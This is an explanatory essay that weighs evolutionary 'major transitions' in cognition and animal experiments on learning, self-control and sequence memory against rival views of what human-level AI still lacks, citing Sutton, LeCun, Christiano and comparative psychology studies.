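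However, a stack with 100 places, each holding one of two letters, is formally a finite-state machine too, because it has a finite number of possible arrangements (2^100). The same is true of every finite computer, and of a brain if it has a limited number of distinguishable states. Petersson (2005) argues on related grounds that a continuous version of the finite-state design is relevant to real brains. The ranking is therefore most useful as a guide to which tasks require impractically large resources under a given design.

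Its standard tests also work poorly on living things. *Aural pattern recognition experiments and the subregular hierarchy* (2011) points out that listeners soon lose track of strings like "people people people left left left", although recognising such strings is the textbook task for a stack. Klein and Barron's defenders could reply that listeners have the right method but run out of memory, since the same people can manage with pencil and paper. *How (not) to Talk to a Plant* applies the ranking to plants and finds that modelling the Venus flytrap, unlike the other species it considers, requires a machine that can count. So either the flytrap has some cognition, or a place in the ranking doesn't show that something thinks.

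In *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition* (2025), Voudouris, Barron and colleagues tested the idea experimentally. They trained small artificial networks, with 32 to 512 neurons, to tell valid from invalid 12-letter strings under grammars of seven levels of difficulty. Some networks were feed-forward, some were recurrent, and some were recurrent with "gates" that control how much of the past to keep, which makes training more stable. After adjustment for size and other differences, the gated networks did best on every grammar. They beat the feed-forward networks by 1.3 percentage points on the easiest grammar (97.8% against 96.5%) and by 3.7 on the hardest (96.5% against 92.8%). Plain recurrent networks did worse than feed-forward ones on most grammars, probably because they are hard to train.

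The team considers this consistent with a major transition. The result is evidence that a change of design can help more as problems get harder. But a network that scores 93% has hardly reached a barrier, and comparing networks of equal size can't show whether a larger feed-forward network would do as well. The short strings also allowed shortcuts. In the hardest grammar, the linked letters were four places apart, so a network that took in five letters at a time could check each link directly, without the more powerful kind of memory the grammar was meant to require.

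The lamination result is more awkward, because lamination is the first transition above the fly. The experimenters imitated it by splitting the networks' inner layers into separate channels that joined at the end. This slightly harmed the recurrent networks and helped the feed-forward ones by less than a tenth of a point. Voudouris and colleagues reply that parallel channels may need some further mechanism to coordinate them, and that the benefits may appear only in tasks like learning songs or making tools. Both suggestions are plausible, but for now the experiment supports only the transition to recurrence, which flies already have, and not the transition to lamination.

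### Are the breaks real?

A list of great advances drawn up by humans is likely to favour whatever humans are good at. Barron and colleagues make this complaint about earlier lists, many of which deal with language or other human specialities. They defend their own scheme on the grounds that it is based on structure, which gives worms and jellyfish their own entries, and that it is a branching tree without humans at the top. In The Conversation, they note that a bee can learn to navigate for kilometres around its hive after less than 20 minutes of flight.

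The defence works well for the early transitions and less well for the last. For insects, its proponents can cite a map of how information moves through the brain. For reflection, they point to the frontal lobes but mostly describe what humans can do, such as use language and divide up labour. This is close to the method they criticise, and it weakens the case for the transition that matters most for human-level AI.

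Critics also object that transition lists lack a single criterion. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry counted a change as a transition if smaller units combined into a new kind of individual or if information passed between generations in a new way. Some of their transitions meet only one of these criteria. Human language, for instance, creates a new channel of inheritance but no new organism. Critics have called their list miscellaneous, and lists of cognitive transitions could have the same problem.

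Saberi replies that transitions in cognition form a category of their own, and that the two best-developed lists of them each apply one criterion consistently. Barron and colleagues use architecture, while Ginsburg and Jablonka use learning. He thinks the lists describe the same events at different levels, since wiring limits what an animal can learn, and what is worth learning affects which wiring is useful. This means neither list is arbitrary by its own standard, but it doesn't explain why one has a break between arthropods and vertebrates and the other doesn't.

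Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, regroups the first steps by how bodies coordinate themselves. In collective coordination, ordinary cells adjust to their neighbours, as when a sponge slowly contracts its whole body to expel waste. Specialised coordination uses dedicated cells such as neurons, and integrated coordination assembles those cells into nerve cords and brains. The collective stage comes before any nervous system, so Nejad Kourki calls it "transition zero". The other two correspond only roughly to the decentralised and centralised architectures. He counts flatworms among the animals whose nervous systems lack much integration, whereas Barron and colleagues use one as their example of centralisation.

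Where the flatworm goes hardly matters for comparing flies with humans, because flies and humans are both past that point. Later changes matter more. Nejad Kourki finds that recurrence, lamination and reflection correspond only loosely to new levels of organisation. He discusses complex brains only briefly, saying they lie outside his expertise, and describes repeated rounds in which parts multiply, specialise and join into larger units. A continuum theorist could cite that description, since no round obviously differs in kind from the one before.

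The differences between brain architectures can also be read as differences in amount. Barron and colleagues class the nematode worm's brain as feed-forward because of its overall flow, but they acknowledge that it has some recurrent connections, or loops. On that account, a fly differs from a worm in how much of its brain consists of loops. Barron and colleagues' best answer is that a transition is hard to cross because animals in between are worse off than those on either side. But nematodes, with a few loops in a mostly one-way brain, are among the most numerous animals on Earth.

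## The case for one decisive barrier

Someone who doubts that there are five breaks may still think that one break matters far more than any other. People who hold this view disagree about where the decisive barrier is. An early-barrier camp thinks the hard part is what animals such as squirrels and cats already do, so a machine that could do it would be close to human-level AI. A late-barrier camp thinks the hard part is something only humans have, so a machine could match a chimpanzee at everything and still lack it.

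### The hard part is what animals do

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error from rewards. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he says of human intelligence, "If we understood a squirrel, I think we'd be almost all the way there". He calls language "a small veneer" on top.

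Sutton starts from how animals learn. An animal acts, senses what follows and adjusts, and nobody shows it the correct output. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his business partner Khurram Javed point out that even a child who hears that the capital of France is Paris has to learn by trial how to make its mouth say the word. A large language model (LLM) instead learns from text what a person would say in a given situation. Sutton thinks this teaches it to predict people rather than the world, and gives it no goal that would make one answer better than another.

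Patel objects that some models also learn by solving mathematical problems, and that one which had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of getting the answer right. Sutton accepts that such a system can have a goal, but says mathematics is a special case, because a machine can calculate what follows from a step in a proof but has to learn from experience what follows from an action in the physical world. The distinction seems sound, but it narrows his claim from LLMs having no goals to a problem with how they learn about the world.

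Sutton's barrier may not lie between flies and humans. On the Sequoia podcast he says that humans and other animals differ by "a question of degree", which was Darwin's position. Flies learn from reward and punishment, so if learning from experience is the hard part, they already do it and LLMs don't. Sutton therefore takes the continuum view of animals but believes that LLMs face a barrier.

Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, thinks trial and error isn't enough. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he says an intelligent system needs a world model, a function s′ = f(s, a) that predicts the next state of the world, s′, from the present state, s, and a possible action, a. A system with a good world model can plan, even in a new situation, by applying the model repeatedly to imagined actions and searching for a sequence that ends in the goal state. LeCun says a pure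 LLM doesn't do this, because it produces one word after another without searching.

He also explains why the method that worked for text has not worked as well for video. The number of possible next words is finite, so a model can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the details in a frame are unpredictable. LeCun wants machines to learn an abstract description that leaves those details out and to use it to make predictions, as a physicist predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

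LeCun says that current systems "don't come close" to animals in understanding the physical world and planning. At a conference in Paris, he said that machines couldn't yet match a ten-year-old or even a cat, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. He also argues that the hardest problem in AI is reaching the level of a dog, according to the description of the podcast episode *EP20* (The Information Bottleneck, 2025). Insects can plan only in an elementary way, if at all, so LeCun's barrier could well lie between a fly and a cat. But he expects to need "a few conceptual breakthroughs", so his view fits the case for a single barrier only loosely.

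### Moravec's paradox and Brooks's dates

Moravec described the pattern behind this view in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Computers could already match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but researchers couldn't give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. He argued that this was because natural selection has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is recent and still inefficient. Picking up a chess piece takes far more processing than playing the game, but we overlook this because it feels effortless.

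If this is right, success at human specialities is weak evidence of how close a machine is to human-level AI. LeCun made a related complaint that systems good at language fool people into thinking they are smart (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox is real. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he says that nobody has tested it and that it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. Adding two numbers is easy for people and machines, so no one publishes papers about it. Predicting the weather on a given day next year is hopeless for both, so few people try. That leaves the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, and looking only at those would suggest a paradox even if difficulty for humans and difficulty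 for machines were unrelated. This selection effect is a good reason not to treat Moravec's paradox as a law, but it doesn't explain away the long delay between chess programs and useful household robots, since many people were working on both.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks used evolutionary dates to argue for an early barrier. *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) puts the first single-celled life at about 3.5 billion years ago, the first insects at 450 million, the immediate predecessors of the great apes at 18 million and humans in roughly their present form at 2.5 million. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. Brooks concluded that language, expert knowledge and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move, sense its surroundings and survive.

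On Brooks's figures, 87% of the history of life had passed before there were insects. But for most of that time life was only single cells, with no nervous systems. If neurons first appeared perhaps 600 million years ago, it took about 150 million years to get from the first neurons to insects, and three times as long to get from insects to us. Counting only the time since neurons appeared therefore suggests that getting from insects to humans was the harder part. Brooks's argument is stronger for the last few million years, although evolution may also have been quick then because of luck.

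Brooks put his view into practice by building robots out of simple skills, such as wandering and avoiding obstacles. Each skill reacted directly to the senses, and wiring decided which one took control. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, describes him as claiming that 97% of human activity works this way, without concepts. Kirsh accepts that a surprising amount of it could, but he doubts that adding more such skills would ever lead to thought. A creature with the concept *red* knows that both apples and paint can be red, can consider whether something it has never seen might be red, and can combine *red* with any other concept it has. Adding more separate reactions wouldn't give a creature without concepts this ability. Kirsh thinks that chimpanzees certainly have concepts, dogs may have the elements of them, and praying mantises have none. If he is right, the decisive barrier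 lies between insects and humans.

Brooks's conclusion about robots is also separate from his conclusion about evolution. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that research on intelligence doesn't need robots, because an operating system or a database is a real environment too. Sutton would agree, since he says a machine that learns from experience could exist entirely on the internet.

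### The hard part is what only humans do

*Darwin's Mistake* (2008), by the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli, disputes Darwin's claim that human and animal minds differ only in degree. They accept that animals can learn about relations they perceive, such as one object being larger than another, but they think only humans reason about relations between relations.

The analogy "a lid is to a pot as a roof is to a house" contains two ordinary relations, covers(lid, pot) and covers(roof, house), and a higher-order one, same(covers, covers). To understand it, you have to see that the lid and the roof play the same role, even though they don't look much alike. Penn and colleagues think this ability also lets people reason about things they can't observe, such as gravity or another person's beliefs, because we know such things only by the roles they play. One new ability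 would then explain many differences between humans and other animals, as the case for a single late barrier requires.

Michael Tomasello, who has compared apes with children for decades, thinks the decisive difference is social. Apes can understand that another animal wants or sees something. Humans can also form a goal together, know that they share it, and take different roles in pursuing it. When two people carry a table, for example, each will wait if the other stumbles. On this account, shared intentions made teaching, language and institutions possible. Tomasello once held that only humans understood others as having intentions at all. He changed his view in the early 2000s, after experiments suggested that chimpanzees do understand some goals. His revision suggests that a line between species may reflect the limits of the tests so far.

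In *Symbols and Mental Programs* (2022), the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues propose that humans store patterns as short programs written in internal languages. Someone who hears high, low, high, low, high, low, high, low can remember "repeat (high, low) four times" instead of eight separate notes. Programs can also contain other programs, so a listener could store a longer tune as "play that, then play it backwards". The theory predicts that people will more easily remember or recognise patterns with shorter programs, even when the patterns are equally long. Dehaene and colleagues argue that this fits human results in several tasks, while simpler models without symbols are enough to explain the results of other primates.

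Unless one of these abilities produced the other two, they can't all be the single decisive one. Engineers would also have to solve very different problems to build each of them. The right training might be nearly enough to make a machine willing to share goals. Computers have run programs made of symbols since the 1940s, so if Dehaene and colleagues are right, machines got past the human barrier before they could recognise an animal. A defender of their view could reply that programmers supplied the symbols, and that the hard part is inventing new ones.

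### Two versions about AI

In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues that human brains have a fairly simple core of intelligence that LLMs lack and AI researchers haven't discovered. His main evidence is that humans invented languages, farming, mathematics and rockets with no one to teach them, and with much the same brains throughout. Byrnes infers that the brain contains a powerful general method of learning, and that LLMs get their abilities largely by imitating what people have produced with it. He expects AI built on this core to go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability with little further research.

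Byrnes may not belong with those who put the barrier between apes and humans. He thinks much of the core is a learning method that the whole cortex uses. Other mammals also have a cortex, so a mouse may have a smaller or less well-tuned version of that method. His barrier is clearer in AI research than among animals.

Thane Ruthenis, an independent AI safety researcher, argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment* (2023) that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't. General intelligence lets a system make sense of unfamiliar kinds of problems, form new concepts for them and build further concepts on those. A system can have many skills without it, and adding more skills doesn't produce it.

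Computers show that such a property is possible. A machine that can only add and multiply can't run every program, however fast it is. With a few more instructions, such as one that chooses the next step according to an earlier result, it can run any program that fits in its memory. But the first general-purpose computers were worse than specialised machines at many jobs, and it took decades of better hardware to change that. General intelligence could likewise be all-or-nothing while performance rose slowly after it appeared. To predict a sudden jump, Ruthenis must also argue that the first system with the property would already have enough computing power to use it well.

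### From chimpanzees to humans

Many people find the late barrier plausible because chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have achieved far less. Their brains have the same main parts, with perhaps a third as many neurons, and our lineages separated only six or seven million years ago. This difference in brains seems too small to explain the gap between cracking nuts with stones and walking on the Moon, unless there was a threshold in between.

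But a threshold needn't be a barrier. If tripling the number of neurons was enough to produce human cognition, the continuum view can still be right, with one steep stretch in the scale. To show that there is a barrier, the late camp must argue that a chimpanzee brain with three times as many neurons would still lack human cognition. No such animal exists, so comparing chimpanzees with humans isn't enough to show this.

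In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues against inferring a threshold from the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. He grants that the comparison would be worrying if natural selection had been favouring technological ability all along, because a slightly larger brain would then have produced an enormous leap despite that steady pressure. But chimpanzees' ancestors survived by finding food, avoiding predators and competing with one another, and skill at science or technology made little difference to how many offspring they had. When a trait has not been selected for, easy improvements to it may not have evolved yet, so it could improve very quickly once conditions changed and it began to matter.

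Christiano adds that selection acts mostly on individuals. Passing on knowledge greatly benefits a group over many generations but benefits the person who passes it on much less. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful from the start. He therefore expects usefulness to rise more steadily in AI than it did in our ancestors.

One rejoinder is that chimpanzees were under some pressure to be clever. They make simple tools, form alliances and learn from each other, so selection must have favored some of the abilities that later helped humans do science. Christiano concedes some overlap, though its extent is hard to measure. Trying to improve something also doesn't guarantee steady progress. Alchemists tried for centuries to make gold and got no closer, because they lacked the necessary physics. If AI researchers train systems to predict text and pass tests, but general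 intelligence is something else, it could appear as a side effect after years in which nobody was improving it directly.

This rejoinder keeps a sudden jump possible, but it assumes that general intelligence is separate from what researchers are improving, which the comparison with chimpanzees was supposed to support. Christiano's reply gives reason to doubt that crossing the threshold was difficult and that AI will advance as suddenly, but it doesn't show that there was no barrier. Even if our ancestors crossed the threshold through an easy change that selection had previously ignored, that change could still have been a new design.

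### What culture explains

Another problem with the comparison is that similar brains can produce vastly different achievements without a threshold in the brain between them. Humans of roughly our kind have existed for about 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time they had no farms, writing or mathematics. Yet almost nobody believes that such a threshold separates us from people of 50,000 years ago. On the Sequoia podcast, Sutton calls the brain of 10,000 years ago "fundamentally the same machine". Human achievements grew because people could learn more from one another.

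The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued that this kind of accumulated culture accounts for much of human success. Patel gives Sutton one of Henrich's examples, that no one could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely. Hunters imitate their elders, sometimes make a small improvement, and pass the result on.

A simple model shows how much learning from others can matter. Suppose each generation keeps a share r of what the previous one knew and adds an amount a of its own. If one generation knows K, the next knows rK + a, and knowledge levels off at K = a/(1 − r). If people keep 90% of what their parents knew, K levels off at 10a. If they keep 99%, it levels off at 100a. A modest improvement in learning from others thus multiplies knowledge tenfold, even if nobody becomes more inventive. If existing knowledge also helps people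 make discoveries, so that a rises with K, knowledge may never stop growing.

The late camp can reasonably answer that a baby from 50,000 years ago would presumably learn to read and do algebra if a family adopted it today, whereas chimpanzees raised in human homes have not done so. Culture can explain why achievements grew so much once humans could take part in it, but something in the brain must explain why chimpanzees can't take part to the same extent. That something could be Tomasello's shared intentions or more neurons. The model works equally well with either, so large achievements are poor evidence about which it was.

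An LLM gets a large part of K from its training data at once, without the thousands of generations that people needed, but it may lack the ability to produce a, the new knowledge. Javed similarly thinks machines should learn from human culture, but says that current systems lack the skill to build new abstractions from their own experience and plan with them.

### What is missing, and what would count against each view

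Sutton thinks the most important missing ability is learning after training. An LLM's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed while people use it. It can take notes or use information it is given, but he doesn't count that as a substitute. Javed mentions one exception, the coding tool Cursor, which updates some of its models with data from many users. Doing this with one user's data is harder because new lessons tend to overwrite old ones. Sutton's view would look much weaker if a system with fixed weights could use its notes to improve at an unfamiliar job over several months as much as a good employee does.

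Sutton also claimed that no AI system had yet learned a model and then planned with it, which is easier to check. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) looks like a counterexample. It learned to predict what mattered about the results of its moves in chess, Go and Atari games without being given the rules, and it used those predictions to look ahead. Javed's version is more careful because he asks for abstractions that the system discovered itself. MuZero did form its own internal description of a game, but it looked ahead one move at a time, whereas people planning a trip think in larger steps, such as taking a flight to another city.

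LeCun's position would be weaker if an LLM with no separate world model could control a robot that did chores in kitchens it had never seen. But he already describes systems that generate many answers and choose the best as "no longer pure LLMs", so he could say the same of any system that succeeded. A fair test would have to specify in advance which additions to the LLM are allowed.

The theory of Penn and colleagues has already faced a test of this kind. In 2023, Holyoak, one of those colleagues, reported with Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu that GPT-3 matched or outperformed university students on several kinds of analogy problems. GPT-3 was a large network trained to predict text, with no built-in system for handling relations. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then found that GPT models did much worse than people when letter puzzles used a scrambled alphabet. Webb and colleagues replied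 that a later model could solve such puzzles when it could write and run code, and they attributed the earlier failures to trouble with counting. If growth alone produced real reasoning about relations, this ability isn't a barrier for machines, even if it was one for apes. An animal that passed equally demanding tests would challenge the theory more directly.

Tomasello's account would lose much of its relevance to AI if a machine could do nearly all cognitive work without forming shared goals with anyone, though shared intentions might still have been necessary for humans to evolve. Byrnes and Ruthenis instead expect LLMs to fall short on long projects that require one new concept after another. They would have to reconsider if LLMs kept improving at such projects as fast as at familiar work. Critics could still suspect that a model had found the crucial ideas in its training data. One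 way to check would be to train a model only on text written before a major discovery, then see whether it could make the discovery and build on it.

The late camp also has to explain why machines could do olympiad mathematics before they could move around a house as well as a cat. If abstract thought were the hard part, we would expect the opposite order. The camp's best reply is that LLMs didn't have to invent abstract thought, because people had already written so much of it down.

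## What tests on animals show

The continuum view predicts that human abilities will appear in weaker forms in tests on other species, and that the species with the fewest neurons will have the weakest forms. The barrier view predicts that every species below a barrier will fail some tasks, however long it is trained. But an animal can also fail because it sees the stimuli poorly, doesn't want the reward or hasn't worked out what the experimenter wants, and much of the argument is about why the animals failed.

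### Insects

In ordinary conditioning, a signal overlaps with the shock or food it predicts. In trace conditioning, the signal ends before the shock or food arrives, so the animal must keep some record of it across the gap. Dylla, Galili and colleagues (2013) note in *Trace conditioning in insects* that, in common tests, vertebrates need the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, for trace conditioning but not for ordinary conditioning.

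Flies have no hippocampus, but they can learn to link a signal to a shock that comes after the signal has ended. Experiments that use smells as the signal are hard to interpret because some odour may linger during the gap. *Reversing Stimulus Timing in Visual Conditioning Leads to Memories with Opposite Valence* (2015) avoids this problem by using coloured light, and the flies still learned to avoid a colour when the shock came after the light had gone off. In 2022 Dhruv Grover and colleagues trained flies in virtual reality while recording from their brains. Certain neurons stayed active during the gap, and their activity faded more slowly with training. Distracting the fly disrupted this pattern. It also weakened the accompanying dopamine signal, but only when there was a gap.

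That sensitivity to distraction suggests something like attention. In 2003 Bruno van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan had found another sign of it, a rhythm in the fly's brain that grew stronger in response to an object if the object was new or they had paired it with heat or a smell.

Flies also prefer larger groups of objects to smaller ones, and Mercedes Bengochea and colleagues showed in 2023 that sugar could train them to reverse the preference. *Numerical Cognition in Bees and Other Insects* (Pahl, Si and Zhang, 2013) reports that bees can apply what they have learned about number to new objects and new numbers, though the insects in the studies it reviews couldn't tell apart quantities above four. These tests need careful controls, because three dots usually cover more area than one, and an animal could be responding to the area instead of the number. *Numerosity as a visual property*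 (Bengochea and Hassan, 2023) discusses evidence that both flies and humans estimate number partly in the visual system, which would make the fly's ability closer to seeing than to arithmetic.

*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) reports a form of culture that many researchers thought only humans had, in which individuals learn from others a behaviour too complex to discover alone. To reach sugar water in a box, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red tab. Pushing the blue tab earned nothing by itself. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened one. The researchers then trained some bees as demonstrators, which took about two days each and required a temporary reward under the blue tab. Of 15 untrained bees that foraged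 alongside a demonstrator, five learned to open the box without ever getting that extra reward.

This is strong evidence against the claim in its simplest form, but the bees learned less than "two steps" suggests. All five learners had watched demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators made two separate pushes succeeded. The learners may therefore have picked up a single movement. Only two of them went on to open ten or more boxes. Humans also came up with the original solution. *Bumblebee social learning outcomes correlate with their flower-facing behaviour* (2024) cautions more generally that simple associative learning can explain the results of many social learning experiments.

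### Self-control and brain size

In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues reported tests of whether animals could hold back an impulse, covering 567 animals of 36 species. In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then replaces the tube with a transparent one, and the animal has to go round to the end instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the wall. In the A-not-B task, the experimenter hides food repeatedly in one place and then moves it to another while the animal watches. Searching the old place counts as an error.

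Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, as Beran (2015) recounts in *The comparative science of “self-control”*. That looks like the smooth rise a continuum theorist would expect. But most of the species were primates and only seven were birds, so Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten jackdaws and ten New Caledonian crows. Each bird had ten trials. Their results stand here beside some of MacLean's:

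| Species | Correct first attempts | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368.4 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Capuchin monkey | 95.9% | 66.6 |
| Gorilla | 94.4% | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89.0 |
| Grey wolf | 77.3% | 127.1 |

A jackdaw scored higher on the task than a gorilla, though its brain has about one per cent of the volume. This rules out brain volume as a common scale for birds and mammals, but it is weaker evidence against the continuum view, because bird brains pack neurons tightly. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported in 2016 that the part of a raven's brain corresponding to the cortex has about 1.2 billion neurons, roughly as many as a capuchin's cortex. Ravens and chimpanzees both reached the maximum score, so the task can't measure how far apart they are.

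Low scores are hard to interpret too. Kabadayi and colleagues' birds were used to transparent surfaces, but four of the bird species in the earlier study improved over their ten trials, which suggests that they were still learning what a transparent wall was. The title of a later paper, *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* (2017), raises this problem.

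On the A-not-B task, by contrast, only monkeys and apes did better than chance, according to a reanalysis of MacLean's data in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds* (2025). Lemurs and their relatives, birds and rodents did not. That would mean there is a break between monkeys and lemurs, but the evidence is thin because each animal had only one trial and the comparison includes just a few bird species and one rodent. Kabadayi and colleagues point out that New Caledonian crows do better at this task after practice in following human hands, so a failure may have little to do with self-control.

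### A general factor in animals

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single statistical quantity, called a general factor, accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. If animals have the same general factor as people, ranking species on a single scale makes more sense.

Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence in 2017 and concluded that general intelligence isn't unique to humans. Some of the best evidence within a species comes from mice. In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, and one factor accounted for 38% of the variation in the mice's scores. Simon Reader and colleagues gathered reports of innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and the extraction of hidden food in 62 primate species, and one factor accounted for about 65% of the variation between species.

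The general factor in mice might partly reflect temperament, because a calm, hungry mouse could do better on every test. Some studies of chimpanzees have found a general factor and others have not. The bigger problem for the continuum view is that the factor could have different causes in mice and in humans. Even if all the other primates shared the same factor, that wouldn't show whether humans reached their level of cognition by having more of it.

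### Small children and apes

Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested that last possibility in 2007. They gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. On physical problems, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing a tool, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right and the orangutans got 59%. On social problems, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution, the children got about 74% right and both kinds of ape got about a third right.

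The children led only on the social problems, which fits Tomasello's view that the decisive difference is social. If human brains were simply better at everything, the children should have led on the physical problems too. But the social tasks required understanding a human, so only the children were dealing with a member of their own species. A fair reversal would be to ask toddlers to learn from a chimpanzee. The study also tested the children at only one age. They later overtake chimpanzees on physical problems as well, either because their social skills let them learn how or because their general ability was still growing when they were tested.

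### Memory for order

A more basic possible break is in memory for the order of events, which people need to follow a sentence or a recipe. In *Memory for stimulus sequences*, Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017) collected 108 experiments in which birds and mammals of 14 species had to tell sequences apart. They left out feats like birdsong, for which a species may have evolved a special mechanism.

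In one of these experiments, a pigeon sees two coloured lights, one after the other. It gets food for pecking after the sequence AB, but not after AA, BA or BB. Pigeons needed about 1,000 trials with each sequence to reach 85% correct. Ghirlanda and colleagues gave people the same task, and the people passed 95% within 25 trials per sequence.

To explain the difference, the paper proposes that animals store a trace of each stimulus but not the order in which the stimuli came. Each trace has a strength m, which grows towards 1 at the rate r₁(1 − m) while the stimulus is present and shrinks at the rate r₂m after it ends. When the animal responds, it can use only the strengths of the traces at that moment.

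Suppose, for illustration, that a trace covers half the remaining distance to 1 in each second that its light is on, and loses four fifths of its strength in each second that the light is off. Each light lasts one second. After AB, the trace of A has risen to 0.5 and fallen back to 0.1, while the trace of B stands at 0.5. Treating the two strengths as coordinates on a map gives a distance between AB and each of the other sequences:

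| Sequence | Trace of A | Trace of B | Distance from AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| BA | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.57 |
| AA | 0.75 | 0 | 0.82 |

AB is easy to tell from AA but hard to tell from BB, because it differs from BB only in leaving a faint trace of A and a somewhat weaker trace of B. If the pigeon must then wait one more second, every trace drops to a fifth of its strength and the distance between AB and BB shrinks to 0.05. Someone who remembers "first A, then B" can still easily tell AB from BB after a short wait, because their first items are completely different.

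Real animals make the errors that this model predicts. They find BB the hardest of the three to tell from AB, and AA the easiest. Across experiments with short sequences, accuracy was 8 percentage points lower when the sequences ended in the same stimulus and 18 points lower when they shared the last two. Accuracy also fell by about 2 points for each extra second of waiting before the response. The model's predictions were off by 5.9% on average over 68 sets of data. That is impressive, although the researchers chose the rates that best fitted the results. Watanabe and Tsuji (2026), in *Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task*, also object that those researchers never compared the model with a rival one.

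If the model is right, this could be a barrier in the sense defined earlier. Making the traces last longer doesn't help an animal tell AB from BA. If they never faded, both sequences in the example would leave A and B at 0.5, so the order would be lost. Reading the traces more precisely would help up to a point, but a reliable memory for order seems to need a different way of storing information.

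Memory for order may also be a barrier that animals had little reason to cross. Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, point out that an animal that distinguishes n stimuli and attends to sequences of length d has to know what to do in up to nᵈ situations. With ten stimuli, there are ten situations if only the latest stimulus matters and 100,000 if the last five do. An animal with a short life may do better by ignoring order. Memory for order is easy to implement in computers, as are reflection and the use of symbols.

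### Bonobos, chimpanzees and a paper towel

The 2017 collection included no experiment designed to test the idea on great apes. In *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) gave four bonobos a version of the pigeon task. The screen showed one of two colours (A or B) for a second and then, after a short gap, the same colour or the other. The bonobo had to press the left button after AB and the right button after AA, BA or BB. After an average of 2,370 trials, the bonobos were still close to chance. Five students reached about 80% correct in 22 trials.

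The bonobos did so badly that poor memory for order can't be the whole explanation. Half the trials were AB, and the other three sequences shared the rest equally. A bonobo that ignored the first colour and pressed left whenever the last colour was B and right whenever it was A would have been wrong only on BB, so 83% of its first answers would have been correct. Two of these bonobos had already matched a colour that had just vanished, with 85% and 88% correct. Their memory was good enough for this shortcut, but they didn't find it, although pigeons do well on the same comparisons. Perhaps they never discovered that the correct button depended on the colours.

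One of the four, Kanzi, scored between 61% and 63% on every sequence. Those scores would normally be well above chance, but they include repeats, because the program repeated a sequence after each error. An animal that guessed and then switched buttons after every mistake would score 67% without telling any sequences apart.

Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, argue that such tasks test whether an animal realises that order matters, as well as whether it can remember the order. They designed a task in which participants can see why the order matters. An experimenter drops two things into an opaque tube. Food falls through into a closed box unless a ball of paper towel is already blocking the tube, so the food is available only if the towel went in first. The participant can point to the tube or choose a smaller reward instead.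 In the causal version, the experimenter tips the tube out, while in the arbitrary version, the reward comes from a separate box.

People found the causal version easier. With 12 trials each, 77 adults averaged 81% on it, against 69% on the arbitrary one. For 239 children, the averages were 78% and 52%. One chimpanzee passed the causal version after 324 trials, far fewer than the bonobos had been given when they failed. No chimpanzee finished the arbitrary version, so the study can't show that the causal story helped apes. The monkeys didn't get through the training.

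In *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) reply that the results further support their view, since only one of 13 chimpanzees succeeded, and slowly. They add that a fading memory trace might explain even that success. They seem right that a large gap remains between people and chimpanzees. But Reindl and colleagues have shown that people's scores on these tasks depend heavily on understanding the question, and nobody has yet removed that difficulty for apes.

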